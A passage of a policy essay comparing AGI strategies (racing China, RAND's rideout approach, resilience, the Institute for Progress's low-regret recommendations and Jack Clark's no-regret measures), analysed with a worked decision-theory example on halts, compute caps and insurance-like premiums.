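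Critics of strategies that aim to beat China often ask what the winner would do next. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines the United States with a year's lead and wonders whether it would sabotage Chinese projects, offer China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth. Sullivan and Feldman do discuss using a lead to block other countries, strengthen defences or hold back to improve safety, but they leave the choice open.

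### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race as a danger to the United States in itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry to recommend making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They intend the strategy to work whatever course AGI takes, and they do not seek to win the race or slow it.

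This makes the strategy acceptable to people who disagree about growth, since it requires no cap and no bet on a date. It is less helpful if the main danger is an American company's own system, as in the AI Futures Project's story about liability. Defences against a foreign military would not help that company decide whether to stop. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), another RAND paper, looks for agreement at a more general level. It argues that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and relations between rival powers are stable enough to allow it. Opponents in the compute debate could accept both conditions and still disagree about a cap, because each side could claim that its policy meets them.

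### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can build powerful models. They also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. In the worked example, this concern corresponds to the 40 points lost under the cap when growth is slow.

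Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic argument. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because companies are adding unpredictable systems to networks that are already complicated and tightly connected. A country's success will then depend on how much of AI's benefit remains after losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 of it to accidents. Another starts two years later but is better prepared and loses only 20. The second country catches up eight years after the first one started, then pulls ahead.

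Jackson compares four futures between great abundance and catastrophe, with increasing damage from AI. He assumes that AI brings large benefits in all four and leaves aside who receives the benefits and bears the costs. He calls resilience a hedge, but under the definitions used for compute measures it is mostly insurance, because its cost does not grow as the future gets better.

Suppose the worked example also includes a resilience programme, which has a premium of 5 and halves the harm from fast growth. Its payoffs are 95, 75 and −55, the same as those of a prepared halt that works 30 per cent of the time. On its own it is a modest form of insurance, but it also makes a failed halt less damaging. If the government buys both, for a total premium of 10, the combination beats the cap under minimax regret once the halt works 35 per cent of the time, down from 52 per cent for the halt alone.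 Under maximin, the threshold falls only from 76 to 70 per cent.

The main objection is that some harms are much easier to cause than to defend against. Fist, Khan and colleagues give the example of biological attacks in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. An attacker mainly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take longer to build. Time is also short in cybersecurity. In 2026 they expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which gave the United States about four months to prepare. If resilience takes ten years to build, it protects people when growth is slow and they need it least.

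### Recommendations with low regret

Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Their 23 recommendations respond to the possibility that AI will take over much of AI research, with little warning to anyone outside the companies. They are unsure whether the benefits of deliberately slowing that research would outweigh the drawbacks, so they look for ways to prepare without committing to a slowdown. They want each measure to target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, and to have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if the danger never materializes. It should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

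Several recommendations would make a halt more reliable. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, and would place some of its staff inside the leading companies. CAISI would publish thresholds for unacceptable risk and plans for moving researchers and chips to safer work when a company crossed one. Fist and colleagues also want a partnership with industry to develop ways of checking how other countries use their chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on this, and none of the technology is mature. They warn that without such technology, governments that wanted to slow the riskiest research might only be able to stop everything.

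"Low regret" in the title has a narrower meaning than regret in Savage's rule. Fist and colleagues mean that a measure costs little if the danger does not appear, so its premium is low. Savage's regret also counts what a government loses by doing too little. In the worked example, taking no measure has zero regret under slow or trend growth and a regret of 120 under fast growth. A list of low-premium measures has low regret in Savage's sense only if the measures also work when growth is fast, and nobody has tested that for most of the 23.

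Export controls fit the low-regret label least well. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and that stricter controls could raise this to well over a hundred times. They think this, combined with measures against copying and theft, could extend America's lead from about eight months to over two years. But the controls could do harm if powerful AI came late, and Sullivan and Feldman describe a world in which they could backfire. Someone can reasonably support the controls as a hedge without believing they are low-regret.

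### Measures that pay only if powerful AI comes soon

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already questioned whether "no regret" actions, his term for policies that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, would be enough. In *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter, Clark (2025) listed several, including independent testing organisations, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. But he was increasingly worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought the list would almost certainly be insufficient if they did.

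The alternatives Clark considered would be harmful mistakes if AI came later. Extreme security could make companies' staff miserable and slow their work until the companies gave it up. Compulsory testing before release would add delays and might provoke a political backlash. Dramatic public warnings about specific misuses could convince politicians, but if the misuses never happened, people might ignore later warnings. Describing a misuse might also give someone the idea. Security appears on both of Clark's lists, as a sensible investment at one level and a risky bet at a higher one, so how far a government takes a measure can matter as much as which measure it picks.

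Clark compared only early and late arrival, gave no probabilities and did not choose between the lists. An online critic read part of the passage as evidence that Anthropic opposed regulation because it might slow technological progress, and argued that a company founded on concern about the race should be explaining the danger to politicians. Another reader replied that Clark was asking whether he should take the costly measures more seriously. The full text supports that reading, but the critic could still object that Clark ended by calling for a larger conversation when, by his own account, there might be less than two years left.

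Some of Clark's costly measures would carry less regret if they depended on a trigger. A legislature could pass a compulsory testing law now that took effect only when AI reached a specified level, and pay for the testers in the meantime. This would replace a hedge with insurance, and whether that was better would depend on how likely it was that the testers would be ready and the trigger would go off in time. A trigger would not work for public warnings, which are useful only before the danger is obvious. Nor would it help if powerful AI arrived within months, because the government would have no time to prepare and would have to choose between a costly rule and no rule.
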